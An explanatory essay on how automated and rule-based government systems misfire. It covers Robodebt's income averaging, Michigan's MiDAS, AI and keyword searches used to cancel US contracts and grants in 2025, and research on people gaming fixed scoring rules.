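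The Robodebt system divided a recipient's total income for a period evenly among its fortnights, a method called income averaging, and compared the result with what the recipient had declared. If the averaged income was too high for the benefit she had received, and she did not show otherwise, the system recorded the apparent overpayment as a debt. Averaged income was a good proxy for actual income only for people whose pay hardly varied.

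Suppose a single woman earns $26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and lives on Newstart Allowance, the main unemployment benefit, from January to June. She declares everything correctly, but her former employer's report covers the whole financial year, which runs from July to June. According to YourLifeChoices' *Newstart changes 20 September 2018* (2018), a single person without children received $550.20 a fortnight at that time and could earn $104 a fortnight before losing any of it. The payment fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned between $104 and $254, and by 60 cents for each dollar above that.

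| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $2,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit paid | $0 | $550.20 |
| Benefit allowed on averaged income | None claimed | $27.60 |

The last figure comes from the reduction that an income of $1,000 would cause:

0.50 × (254 − 104) + 0.60 × (1,000 − 254) = $522.60

Over 13 fortnights this adds up to a debt of $6,793.80, although she owes nothing. Until early 2017 the system also automatically added a 10 percent "recovery fee" to many debts. That fee would raise the total to $7,473.18, more than the $7,152.60 she received in benefits.

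Averaging also understated her income from July to December, but this could not offset the false debt because she had claimed no benefit then. People who received benefits all year sometimes gained from averaging. The department had never modeled how often averaging overstated or understated debts, according to *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the Commonwealth Ombudsman's report on complaints to the office.

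One of those complaints closely resembles the example. Ms H stopped working for a business in November 2010, moved away and told Centrelink this when she claimed Newstart. Her employer's tax record covered the whole year, so the system spread her pay across all 12 months, and she received a debt notice for $5,874.53. The department eventually reduced the debt to zero.

Many of the people the system assessed had uneven incomes. The social policy researcher Peter Whiteford, writing on Austaxpolicy, gives the example of students, whose academic year does not match the tax year. Parliament had foreseen uneven incomes, which is why the Act counted income by the fortnight. This differs from the cases that worried Merton, which rule-makers had not foreseen.

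### What staff had done before

The department had compared its records with the tax office's for years and found about 300,000 discrepancies annually. Staff investigated roughly the 20,000 that looked most serious, as follows:

1. A compliance officer checked the file and contacted the recipient, who might be able to explain the discrepancy.
2. If an overpayment still seemed likely, the officer required payslips or similar evidence.
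3. If that did not settle the matter, the officer used legal powers to get fortnightly payroll records from the employer.
4. The officer entered the actual earnings into a calculator to see whether there was a debt. Guidelines allowed averaging only after the officer had tried every possible way to find out the actual figures.

Robodebt dropped the third step and made the fourth step's last resort the default. A letter told recipients to go online and confirm or correct their income. If they did not respond or left gaps in their answers, the system averaged their income. A discrepancy had previously given staff a reason to investigate, but now it was enough to establish a debt unless the recipient could disprove it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes a later public inquiry's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating debts and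 notifying people of them.

Catherine Holmes, a retired judge, led the Royal Commission into Robodebt. Its overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), explains why the debts were so hard to disprove. The department asked about earnings from up to five years earlier, although its website had told recipients to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed, and many letters went to old addresses. The department also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to respond online.

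People could answer truthfully and still be given a debt they did not owe. Mr S, a casual security guard who told the Ombudsman he had claimed benefits only when he was not working, saw the correct annual total on the screen and confirmed it. Because he had confirmed the total, the system averaged it and calculated a debt of $3,777.43, which the department reduced to zero after reassessing him.

The department had good reason to expect that averaging would become routine. In a 2015 pilot, only 40 percent of recipients made contact after the first letter. By January 27, 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 percent of those it had assessed.

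### The savings target

The government adopted the scheme in its May 2015 budget as part of a package it expected to save $1.7 billion over five years. Most of the savings were to come from matching employment income. The department planned 866,857 reviews covering three past financial years and expected gross savings of $1.1 billion, or about $1,270 per review. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, the work would have taken 43 years, so the savings depended on keeping staff out of the process.

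The estimate also treated discrepancies as overpayments. Staff had already reviewed the 20,000 or so most serious discrepancies for each year, and the commission thought these cases had probably yielded most of the money. The scheme never achieved its predicted savings.

Officials knew about the legal problem before the system existed. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, warned that averaging might be inconsistent with the Act. A February 2015 memo to ministers mentioned that the law would have to change. By March, the proposal going to Cabinet did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was necessary and that the way the government assessed income would stay the same, which was false.

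A savings target therefore replaced the purpose of paying benefits by the fortnight. This goal displacement had little to do with ritualism. Ministers wanted savings, and some of the officials who tried to provide them knew that the law was an obstacle.

### Why the scheme lasted so long

By January 2017, newspapers were widely reporting false debts, and the government could have stopped the scheme then. Instead, officials obtained new internal legal advice that permitted averaging as a last resort but cited no statute or case. They gave it to the Ombudsman's office, along with a false explanation of why it differed from the 2014 advice.

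Glenn's report of April 2017 recommended many improvements but concluded that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. This assurance was weak because the department had stopped collecting the information that mattered. A later paper, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Lessons learnt about digital transformation and public administration* (2017), acknowledged that the calculation had not changed but the information going into it had.

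Glenn also noted that about 20 percent of people who received letters turned out to have no debt, much the same as under the manual process. But the comparison is little help in assessing the other 80 percent, because staff had usually checked the actual earnings of people in that group before Robodebt, whereas under Robodebt many of them had not replied.

Some people appealed to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which set aside a number of debts because averaging alone could not prove them. The department therefore had repeated evidence that its proxy failed, but it corrected only those people's records and continued to average everyone else's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so the next person to appeal was unlikely to know about them.

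### The courts and the inquiries

Two recipients, Madeleine Masterton and Deanna Amato, took their cases to the Federal Court in 2019. The department tried to end Masterton's case by recalculating her debt as zero, which would have avoided a ruling. But in September the government's Solicitor-General advised that averaged tax data could not establish a debt without evidence of steady income. In November the government settled Amato's case and accepted a court declaration to that effect. It stopped raising debts on averaged income alone, and in 2020 it promised to refund what it had collected.

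In June 2021, Murphy approved a further settlement of about $112 million in a class action. He declared that decisions based solely on averaging were invalid, and wrote that officials and ministers should have seen the problem. But he found little evidence that they knew they were acting unlawfully, and remarked that a "stuff-up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy.

The Royal Commission reported in July 2023, after obtaining more than 958,000 documents from the government. It found "dishonesty and collusion" to conceal that the scheme had no legal basis. Some recipients then used the documents to reopen the class action, alleging that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was.

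The parties agreed on a new settlement in 2025. In June 2026, Beach (2026) set aside the 2021 orders in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* and approved payments of up to $548.5 million, including up to $475 million in compensation, on top of the original $112 million. The settlement also covers people who developed a psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt had materially contributed to that death. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) puts the scheme's cost to the government at more than $2.4 billion, well above the savings the government had hoped for.

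Because the parties settled, no court tried the allegation about what officials knew. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) examined the conduct of six people the Royal Commission had referred to it, and found that two had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled Social Services officials while they prepared the 2015 proposal, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It found that the other four, including former minister Scott Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct. The investigators did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, because key admissions would have been inadmissible in a criminal trial.

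### From caseworkers to system designers

In 2002 the Dutch scholars Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis described how computers were changing large public agencies, using their country's student grants and traffic fines as examples. They began with street-level bureaucracy, the political scientist Michael Lipsky's term for agencies in which caseworkers meet clients and use their own judgment. In a screen-level bureaucracy, caseworkers enter facts into a computer that guides or largely determines the decision. In a system-level bureaucracy, the computer handles ordinary cases from start to finish, and the remaining staff mostly design the system, manage it or answer questions from the public.

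Bovens and Zouridis argued that automation does not abolish discretion, because turning a statute into a program requires many choices, such as which records count as income and what happens when a figure is missing. A designer's poor choice affects everyone the program assesses, rather than just one caseworker's clients. Legislators and courts may also find it hard to see that anyone has made a choice.

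When a fortnightly income figure was missing, Robodebt used an average instead, and this determined the outcome of most early cases. The Act required actual fortnightly income, so averaging broke the letter of the law as well as defeating its purpose, even when the system followed its program exactly.

The account needs some adjustment to fit Robodebt. Senior managers, rather than programmers, made the crucial choice, and staff were still needed. The online system worked so badly that the department had to hire many temporary workers to deal with inquiries, and compliance officers corrected many of the debts by hand.

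### Michigan's fraud system

The American state of Michigan had already made a similar mistake. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, a system to detect unemployment benefit fraud by claimants. In some cases it spread a worker's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter, so that people appeared to have worked during weeks when they claimed benefits. It sent them questionnaires, often through online accounts they no longer checked, and could find them guilty of fraud if they did not answer in time. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefit.

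The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the system's fully automated fraud findings and concluded that 93 percent were wrong. A larger review in 2017 covered 40,195 automated findings and 22,589 in which staff had played some part. The agency reversed 85 percent of the automated findings and 44 percent of the others. The two groups may have contained different kinds of cases, so staff involvement may not explain the whole gap. The lower reversal rate suggests that human involvement helped, but it was still high enough to make staff a poor safeguard.

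### Was automation to blame?

One could argue that Robodebt was simply an unlawful policy that happened to run on a computer. The best evidence comes from its first year, beginning in July 2015, when the online system was not ready and staff applied the new approach by hand to 100,000 discrepancies. They too relied on tax data to raise debts when people did not respond, so the policy would have produced false debts without the program. Glenn also found that the online system could calculate a debt accurately if a recipient entered her actual fortnightly earnings, so a lawful program on the same computers would not have produced the false debts.

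The manual phase also gives a rough idea of how much automation added. Once staff no longer had to obtain employers' records, reviews rose from about 20,000 a year to 100,000 over the roughly one-year phase. The department planned about 783,000 for 2016–17, using the online system. The policy change therefore accounts for a roughly fivefold increase, and automation for a further, almost eightfold one. Staff numbers may also have changed, and the last figure was only a plan. But by late 2016 the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, about as many as it had once investigated in a year.

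This volume also made the policy more attractive. Ministers could book savings of more than a billion dollars because the system cost little to run on each additional person. A manual scheme could have been just as unlawful, but its projected savings would have been much smaller.

Automation also allowed debts to go to collection before anyone had checked them. Ms G, who also complained to the Ombudsman, received a debt notice for $2,914.20 a few days before giving birth. She emailed for an explanation, and a staff member tried once to reach her. The system then automatically passed the debt to a collection agency while she was caring for a sick newborn. When an officer later looked at her payslips, the debt fell to $610.07.

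During the manual phase, everyone who responded spoke to an officer who could listen to an explanation and enter the right figures. The online system removed that conversation, though talking to an officer had never guaranteed accuracy. The first officer to review Ms H's case wrongly decided that she had worked all year, and the demand for $5,874.53 went ahead.

Other harms came entirely from human decisions. Officials misled colleagues and the Ombudsman, left the telephone number off the letters and ignored the tribunal's reasoning. Ministers attacked critics in the media instead of suspending the scheme. These decisions kept Robodebt going for almost three years after its faults became public.

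The uniformity of the errors had one advantage once the recipients reached court, because Murphy could describe the mistake in a single declaration that covered everyone affected. Individual caseworkers might have made many different mistakes, each requiring its own appeal.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies explain automated decisions in plain language, provide a clear way to challenge them and publish the rules behind them so that independent experts can check them. It also suggested a body to audit such systems. Terry Carney, a legal scholar and former tribunal member who had criticized Robodebt's legality, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the deeper structural sources of harm. Publishing the rules would probably have exposed Robodebt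 sooner, because it takes no technical expertise to see what is wrong with dividing a casual worker's annual pay by 26. But government lawyers had raised that objection with the department before the scheme began, and the department went ahead anyway.

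## Keyword and AI searches under US executive orders

The statute misapplied in Robodebt specified what to look for, a person's income in a given fortnight. In early 2025, American agencies used computers to search photographs, contracts and grants by much vaguer criteria. In Executive Order 14151, signed on January 20, President Trump told agencies to end programs and grants for diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "to the maximum extent allowed by law". The order did not define DEI, as the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), a brief in a later lawsuit, points out. Order 14222, of February 26, gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants and to end or change them "where appropriate" to reduce spending or advance the administration's policies.

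Whether these orders were good policy is a separate matter from whether the searches found what their authors wanted to find.

### The Pentagon's photographs

The Department of Defense's *Digital Content Refresh* (2025), a memo dated February 26, gave military units until March 5 to remove and archive all articles, photos and videos that "promote" DEI. A unit that could not clear its social media accounts in time had to hide everything it had posted during the Biden administration until someone had reviewed it. The memo's definition of DEI content, quoted by the defense news site SpaceWar, included, but was not limited to, material promoting critical race theory, "gender ideology", quotas or cultural awareness months.

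The department ran more than 1,000 public websites. Bertrand, Britzky and Liebermann, in *Military was instructed to search keywords including ‘first’ and ‘history’*, report that units were told to search for such words and to interpret the order "broadly". An Army memo listed 59 words. One was "respect", which is among the Army's seven core values, according to *Army Deleting Online Content Related to Women, Minorities* (2025). The Associated Press' *The Pentagon's DEI purge* (2025) reports that a program did much of this work by adding "DEI" to the web address of each item in which it found a listed word, which marked the item for removal.

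Copp, Baldor and Vineys (2025) obtained a copy of the resulting database and reported in *Pentagon flags 26,000 images for removal in DEI purge* that it contained more than 26,000 images. One official expected the total to reach as many as 100,000 once units had gone through social media. The database included images of the Enola Gay, the aircraft that dropped the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, apparently because of the word "gay". Photos of a dredging project in California seem to have been included because an engineer had the surname Gay, and a photo of Army biologists because they were recording the gender of fish.

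These are the best-known errors, but they may not be typical. Copp and colleagues found that the vast majority of the flagged items concerned women and minorities, and many mentioned commemorative months, which the memo explicitly covered. Officials had no settled standard, so nobody could calculate an error rate. In late March they were still asking whether military "firsts", such as the first female fighter pilot, counted as history they could restore. The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, did not declare that "History is not DEI" until March 20, two weeks after the deadline.

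People checked some of the material, though often in a hurry. The Marine Corps had one civilian available for the work, who had identified at least 10,000 images for removal by early March. Doing that in a 40-hour week would allow about 14 seconds per image, or less if the person also looked at images that were kept. Officials told the Associated Press that they erred on the side of removal because senior leaders could lose their jobs over a post left online. This fear resembles the insecurity that Blau thought made officials cling to rules.

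Soon after the January order, the Air Force briefly withdrew training courses that included videos of the Tuskegee Airmen, the first Black American military pilots, and the White House complained of "malicious compliance". If so, this was a version of Crozier's strike, in which employees follow orders to the letter to cause trouble. Officials may delete the same video out of fear or defiance, so the deletion alone cannot show which explanation is right.

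On March 7 a Pentagon social media account dismissed reports about the Enola Gay as "fake news". By March 20 Parnell was blaming "AI tools and other software" for incorrect removals. But an official told Fox News that employees had done the original flagging, with little oversight. Both accounts could be partly true, because many commands carried out the order in different ways. In *Defense Department Reassesses Archived Content*, an article from the department's own news service, Lopez confirmed that the department had archived some content by mistake and was reviewing it.

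The department restored pages about the baseball player and Army veteran Jackie Robinson, the Navajo Code Talkers and a Japanese American regiment. OPB's *Pentagon restores histories of Navajo Code Talkers, other Native veterans* (2025) reports that Code Talker pages mentioning Native American Heritage Month stayed offline, consistent with the memo. At least two images of the Enola Gay were still missing on March 22. Officials expected many other posts to be permanently lost, partly because some units had kept only screenshots.

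### Contracts marked "munchable"

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began canceling contracts before it had an AI tool. Its press release of March 5, 2025, *VA to terminate 585 non-mission-critical or duplicative contracts*, announced the first cancellations after a review of nearly 2,000 contracts. The VA aimed to spend the money on health care and benefits for veterans instead. The Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee's *Letter to Secretary Collins*, which criticizes the department, says officials had first planned more than 870 cancellations and had to reverse some of them.

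On March 17 Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer with no experience of health care or government, joined the effort. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a White House body created that January to cut spending. He told ProPublica (2025), which obtained his code, that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. He finished the first version of his tool on his second day. ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts* reproduces the instructions, which worked as follows:

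1. The program gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of a contract, or about 2,500 words.
2. The model extracted details such as the contract's value and purpose, and wrote "Not found" where it could not find them.
3. The model read the same 10,000 characters again and decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning suitable for cancellation. Direct patient care was safe. Services "multiple layers removed" from veterans' care were munchable, as were those that VA employees could easily provide themselves.
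4. Lavingia gave VA employees the list, with the munchable contracts at the top.

The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts. It also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, though some were worth as little as $35,000. Adding up those valuations would have shown that something was wrong, because they come to $37.4 billion, more than half of the $67 billion that the VA gave as the value of all its contracts.

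Other errors arose because the model lacked information. It flagged internet service for VA offices because the service was far removed from clinical care. It also flagged maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The prompt protected the maintenance of critical medical equipment, but the model had found no information about this contract and classified it as administrative services. Missing information therefore counted against the contract, much as missing payslips counted against Robodebt recipients. More than 500 contracts were on the list because VA employees could supposedly do the work. But the VA had a hiring freeze and was planning to cut about 80,000 jobs, which the model could not have determined from a contract.

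Lavingia told ProPublica that he would never recommend running his code and simply following its output. He and the VA both said that people reviewed contracts before canceling them, and Lavingia said that VA staff fixed the incorrect values. Such a review was feasible, since a dozen people could have spent an hour on each flagged contract within a month. But reviewers also need a fair chance to object, and earlier in the year, before the tool existed, some VA employees had only a few hours to defend a contract. One internal email limited their justification to 255 characters.

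ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had canceled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments. This doesn't prove that the tool caused the cancellations, since officials might have chosen some of those contracts anyway. The VA's records were not much help in determining this. House Veterans' Affairs Committee Democrats reported in *Takano, Blumenthal, King, Colleagues Demand Full Accounting of Cancelled VA Contracts* that a list of more than 445 cancellations the department gave Congress in May included at least 80 contracts that had ended under the previous administration.

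The VA defended the review as a "commonsense precedent". *VA Shuffles Money from Canceled Contracts* (2025) reports that the department also told Congress it would move $343 million from canceled contracts to a program that pays for veterans to see doctors outside the VA. This use matches the stated purpose, but it does not show that the canceled services were unnecessary. In June 2025, members of the Senate Veterans' Affairs Committee (2025) asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

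### Humanities grants

The clearest record comes from the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds scholarship, because grant recipients sued and obtained emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony. The federal court's ruling, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (McMahon, 2026), reconstructs what happened.

NEH staff first rated grants awarded since January 2021 as high, medium, low or "not applicable", by how much they seemed to involve DEI or the other subjects in the orders. Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before. Fox had already searched the grant descriptions for words on a list he named "Detection Codes", which included "equality", "citizenship", "melting pot" and "tribal". The law that governs the NEH authorizes it to support work reflecting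 the culture of "a minority, inner city, rural, or tribal community", so a search for "tribal" could pick out grants for work that the law specifically authorizes.

Fox next used ChatGPT to look for DEI among the grants that staff had rated "not applicable". He pasted in each grant's short description, asked whether it "relate[d] at all to DEI", and requested a yes or no with an explanation in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI, and conceded that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

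ChatGPT answered yes for a history of how the plastics industry influenced building codes and waste programs. Its explanation summarized the project and added the tag "#DEI", but mentioned nothing else related to diversity. It also answered yes for a project to recover ancient writings attributed to Moses, which could offer insight into Jewish thought, and for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs.

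Flagging a book about American women in Paris was a different kind of error. Order 14151 directed agencies to identify recipients of money to "provide or advance" DEI programs, services or activities, but Fox asked ChatGPT only whether a project related to DEI at all. A history of women arguably does, even if it advances no such program, so ChatGPT may have given a reasonable answer to a question that was broader than the order.

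Searching grants that staff had already cleared also made false alarms likely. Suppose staff had cleared 1,000 grants, 20 of them wrongly. If ChatGPT caught 18 of those but also flagged one in five of the other 980, it would flag 214 grants, and 196 of them, more than nine in ten, would be mistakes. Someone would have had to read the applications to tell the 18 correct flags from the 196 wrong ones.

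The agency's acting chairman, Michael McDonald, objected to many of the choices. On the morning before the terminations began, he emailed the DOGE employees that for many grants there was "no justification for canceling the project's funding", but added that the decision was theirs. They rejected his advice. Between April 1 and 3, the government ended more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million. According to the American Council of Learned Societies, that was 97 percent of the agency's grants, and the process took 22 days.

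The government argued that it had lawfully carried out the president's directives and reduced spending. Adam Wolfson, another NEH leader, testified that Fox and Cavanaugh made clear they were looking for any grants that did not fit the new administration's priorities, not only those related to DEI. McDonald described the objective as a "clean slate". If that was the aim, ChatGPT's mistakes did little to hinder it, because nearly every grant was going to end regardless. Fox testified that he used ChatGPT to "highlight why [a] grant may relate to DEI", which suggests that it partly served to supply reasons for decisions officials already wanted to make.

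On May 7, 2026, Judge Colleen McMahon ruled that the terminations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE lacked legal authority to make them. Middle Tennessee State University's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) notes that she permanently barred the government from enforcing them. The order did not require immediate payment, according to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE's Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*. The executive orders had told agencies to act within the law, so by the court's findings the method did not meet the orders' own terms.

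### Keywords and prompts as proxies

A keyword search for "gay" matches text about the Enola Gay, a bomber, as well as text about sexual orientation. Matching only whole words would not help, because "Gay" is a whole word in the aircraft's name. A keyword search also misses an article that promotes a diversity program without using any listed term. A language model could avoid both mistakes, since it can usually infer a word's meaning from context.

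But keyword errors are easier to diagnose. Anyone can see which word caused a photo to be flagged, remove that word from the list and run the search again. A language model may give a plausible reason for a wrong answer. Its explanation for flagging the ceiling lifts sounds sensible, so a reviewer who hasn't read the contract will probably agree with it. The plastics explanation was more useful because a careful reader could tell from it alone that it didn't justify ChatGPT's answer.

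Some of the missing facts would have been easy to supply. ProPublica notes that other OpenAI models could read over 50 times as much text as Lavingia's tool used, and someone could have told the model about the hiring freeze. Both prompts also pushed the model to give a verdict. ChatGPT could answer only yes or no about a grant, and the VA's prompt allowed "N/A" only for modifications to existing contracts. If the model had been able to answer "cannot tell", someone with the full text could have reviewed the ceiling lift contract.

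A missing standard is harder to fix. The Pentagon's leaders had not decided whether a story about the first female fighter pilot promoted DEI, so neither a longer word list nor a better model could have determined the answer. The leaders could have settled many such questions by reviewing a few hundred flagged photos before anyone removed them.

The people running the searches also had more reason to worry about missing something than about flagging too much. Pentagon officials feared the consequences of a post left online, and Fox rechecked the grants that staff had cleared. The VA prompt contained a list of "clarifications based on past analysis errors", and every one was an instruction to flag more contracts. Lavingia thought a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version was not aggressive enough. If people correct only a search's misses, it will flag more and more items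 that they never meant to include, whether it uses keywords or a language model.

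## How people adapt to fixed rules that machines enforce

Unlike the photographs and contracts in those searches, people can react to the criteria officials choose. An applicant who learns what a machine checks may change what it records about her, which is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. Chinese officials did this when they stuffed cotton into pollution samplers. Borrowers, job seekers and poor families have a similar reason to try whenever a fixed rule decides whether they get something they want.

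### Strategic classification

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, described the problem as a game between an enforcer, "Jury", and the person it judges, "Contestant". Their example is school admissions. Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a computer looking for promising pupils might count the books. Parents who found out could fill an attic with books that nobody reads. The game runs as follows:

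1. Jury studies past cases and publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others.
2. Contestant looks at the rule and works out the cheapest change to her features that would get her accepted.
3. She makes the change if acceptance is worth more to her than the change costs. Otherwise she does nothing.
4. Jury applies the rule to her new features, but the decision is correct only if it matches what she deserved on her original ones.

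Jury moves first and has to keep to its rule, so it does best with the rule that will work best after everyone has reacted. That may not be the rule that best fits past cases.

Suppose a lender's computer gives applicants a score from 0 to 100, and the lender wants to approve everyone whose true score is at least 60. Five hundred people apply, ten at each whole-number true score from 41 to 90. A loan is worth $620 to each applicant. An applicant can fake extra points for $50 each, perhaps by moving money between accounts to make them look busier, but this doesn't make her more likely to repay. Twelve points cost $600 and thirteen cost $650, so nobody will fake more than twelve.

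With a pass mark of 60, everyone whose true score is between 48 and 59 fakes the missing points, and the lender approves 120 people it wanted to refuse. To keep them out, it must raise the mark to 72, which someone with a true score of 59 can't quite reach by faking. Qualified applicants with true scores between 60 and 71 then have to fake points too.

| Pass mark | Unqualified people approved | Qualified people who must fake | Cost to the qualified |
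|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 120 | 0 | $0 |
| 66 | 60 | 60 | $10,500 |
| 72 | 0 | 120 | $39,000 |

Applicants spend $39,000 on faking at each of the three marks. Raising the mark only shifts this spending from unqualified people to qualified ones. The lender may not notice, because with the mark at 72 it approves exactly the 310 people it wanted.

Honest applicants near the cutoff lose the most. If 40 of the 120 qualified people between 60 and 71 think faking is wrong, or don't know that it is possible, the lender refuses all 40.

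In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) define the social burden as the average cost that qualified people must pay to be accepted. In the example, it rises from zero to about $126 per qualified applicant. They prove that, for a broad class of costs, an enforcer who guards against gaming by becoming more accurate always increases this burden. They suggest that enforcers consider marks between the two extremes. A mark of 66 would halve the lender's mistakes for a little over a quarter of the cost to qualified people.

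The burden can also fall unevenly. If each extra point costs some applicants $100 because they have less money to move around, they can afford to raise their scores by only six points. At a mark of 72, the lender then refuses those with true scores from 60 to 65, though it approves others who are equally creditworthy. Milli and colleagues also examined 301,536 American credit scores. Among people who repaid their debts, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so a higher mark would burden them more. The researchers calculated this burden from an assumed cost per point and did not measure what anyone paid.

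The lender's problem is simple because everything depends on one score. Hardt and colleagues found an efficient way to choose a nearly optimal rule when costs have a fairly simple structure, but proved that, under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient method exists for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the second result, under a similar assumption, to finding a rule that is merely better than very similar rules. An enforcer who wants to anticipate every reaction may therefore face a much harder calculation than the people reacting, who each need to find only one way to get past the rule.

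### Gaming and real improvement

The lender's applicants gain only points, but a student who studies to pass an exam also learns something, so a school may want her to react to the rule. In *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents To Invest Effort Strategically?*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018) asked when an evaluator can design a rule that leads people to choose the kind of effort the evaluator wants.

Suppose a teacher grades homework and a test. An hour of study adds 2 points to each, while an hour of copying a friend's answers adds 3 points to the homework and nothing to the test. If both count equally, an hour of study raises the final grade by 2 points and an hour of copying by only 1.5, so students study. If only the homework counts, students copy, because an hour of copying raises the final grade by 3 points and an hour of study still raises it by 2.

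Now suppose that an hour of copying adds five points to the homework, and an hour of memorizing leaked questions adds five to the test. An hour split evenly between these tricks adds 2.5 points to each, which beats studying under any weighting. The teacher can't fix this by changing the weights and must make the tricks harder or measure something else. Kleinberg and Raghavan use the same reasoning to show that if people can score better on the measured features by moving their effort from what the evaluator wants to something else, no rule based on those features will make them do what the evaluator wants.

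English hospitals avoided the worst of this under the four-hour target, because treating patients sooner was often a practical way to meet it.

### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s Colombia began scoring families by poverty to direct welfare to those who needed it most. Municipal officials interviewed families at home, and a computer program from the central government turned the answers into a score from 0, the poorest, to 100. The formula covered housing, utilities, education and the makeup and income of the household. Urban families scoring 47 or less could get subsidized health insurance.

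Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the records of about 18 million people in Colombian towns and cities between 1994 and 2003. At first many people believed that an interview was enough to qualify, and municipalities conducted unusually many interviews before mayoral elections. Sometime after July 1997, the government explained the scoring formula to municipal officials in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 the number of people dropped sharply at scores just above 47, and the drop grew larger through 2003.

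Colombia had a recession in 1999, but that would not explain why the number of people drops at a score of exactly 47. Camacho and Conover also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, in which people had nothing to gain from a low score, and found no such drop.

Officials seem to have done much of the manipulation. The scores mostly matched the answers on file, so whoever lowered them had usually changed the answers rather than the scores themselves. Camacho and Conover found about 415,000 people whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of others interviewed in the same municipality and month. Of these, 97 percent scored below 47, compared with about half of the people in the 1993 survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighborhoods on a single day, all with a score of 31 and the same supervisor, coordinator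 and data entry person.

The drop at 47 was also larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in interviews from the six months before a vote. This suggests that local politicians were using eligibility to win support. By a rough estimate, three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of 7 percent of the health and social security budget. Some of them may have been poor in ways the formula missed, so the money may not all have been wasted.

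The program applied the formula correctly to nearly every family, but the subsidies still went to many people the formula was meant to exclude. The program scored each family separately, so it could not detect a problem that anyone comparing the 45,000 records would have seen. Officials who knew the formula knew which answers to change, and changing them took only some typing.

Families also adapt, although deceiving an interviewer takes more work. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024) found sizable bunching at a welfare cutoff in the country of Georgia, caused by the households themselves. In Indonesia, Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues found that adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16 percent in a later survey.

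### Paying Kenyans to mislead an app

Colombia's records show where scores changed, but not how people would have behaved under a different rule. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025), in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, tested this with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Many Kenyans borrow through apps that use applicants' phone activity to decide whom to lend to. The researchers could not legally make loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use and paid people according to what it predicted about them.

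In some weeks participants received a fixed payment whatever they did, which showed their normal behavior. In other weeks the app paid for one randomly chosen behavior, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. Finally, it offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to people whose phone use made them look like high earners, for instance. In this last stage, the researchers randomly varied whether the app used a standard rule or one that took manipulation into account, and whether participants saw the formula.

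People changed some behaviors much more easily than others. Each extra cent of reward changed the number of texts they sent 49 times as much as the number of people they called during the workday, although the estimate for texts was imprecise. People also differed in their ability to game the rule, and someone at the 90th percentile found manipulation about twice as easy as someone at the 10th. These differences between people matter because if everyone inflated a behavior equally, their ranking would stay the same and the rule could subtract the inflation.

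The researchers assumed that each further change in a behavior costs a person more than the last. She then stops when the next unit costs as much as it earns:

change in behavior = reward per unit ÷ cost parameter

The standard rule for finding high earners deducted 0.395 cents for each text a person sent, and the estimated cost parameter for texts was 0.035. A typical participant would therefore be expected to send about 11 fewer texts a week. The rule also paid 0.625 cents for each outgoing call, but calls had a cost parameter of 0.48, so the expected increase was only about one call. The rule designed to account for manipulation kept most of the weight on calls but cut the deduction for texts to 0.107 cents, which lowers the expected reduction to about three texts a week.

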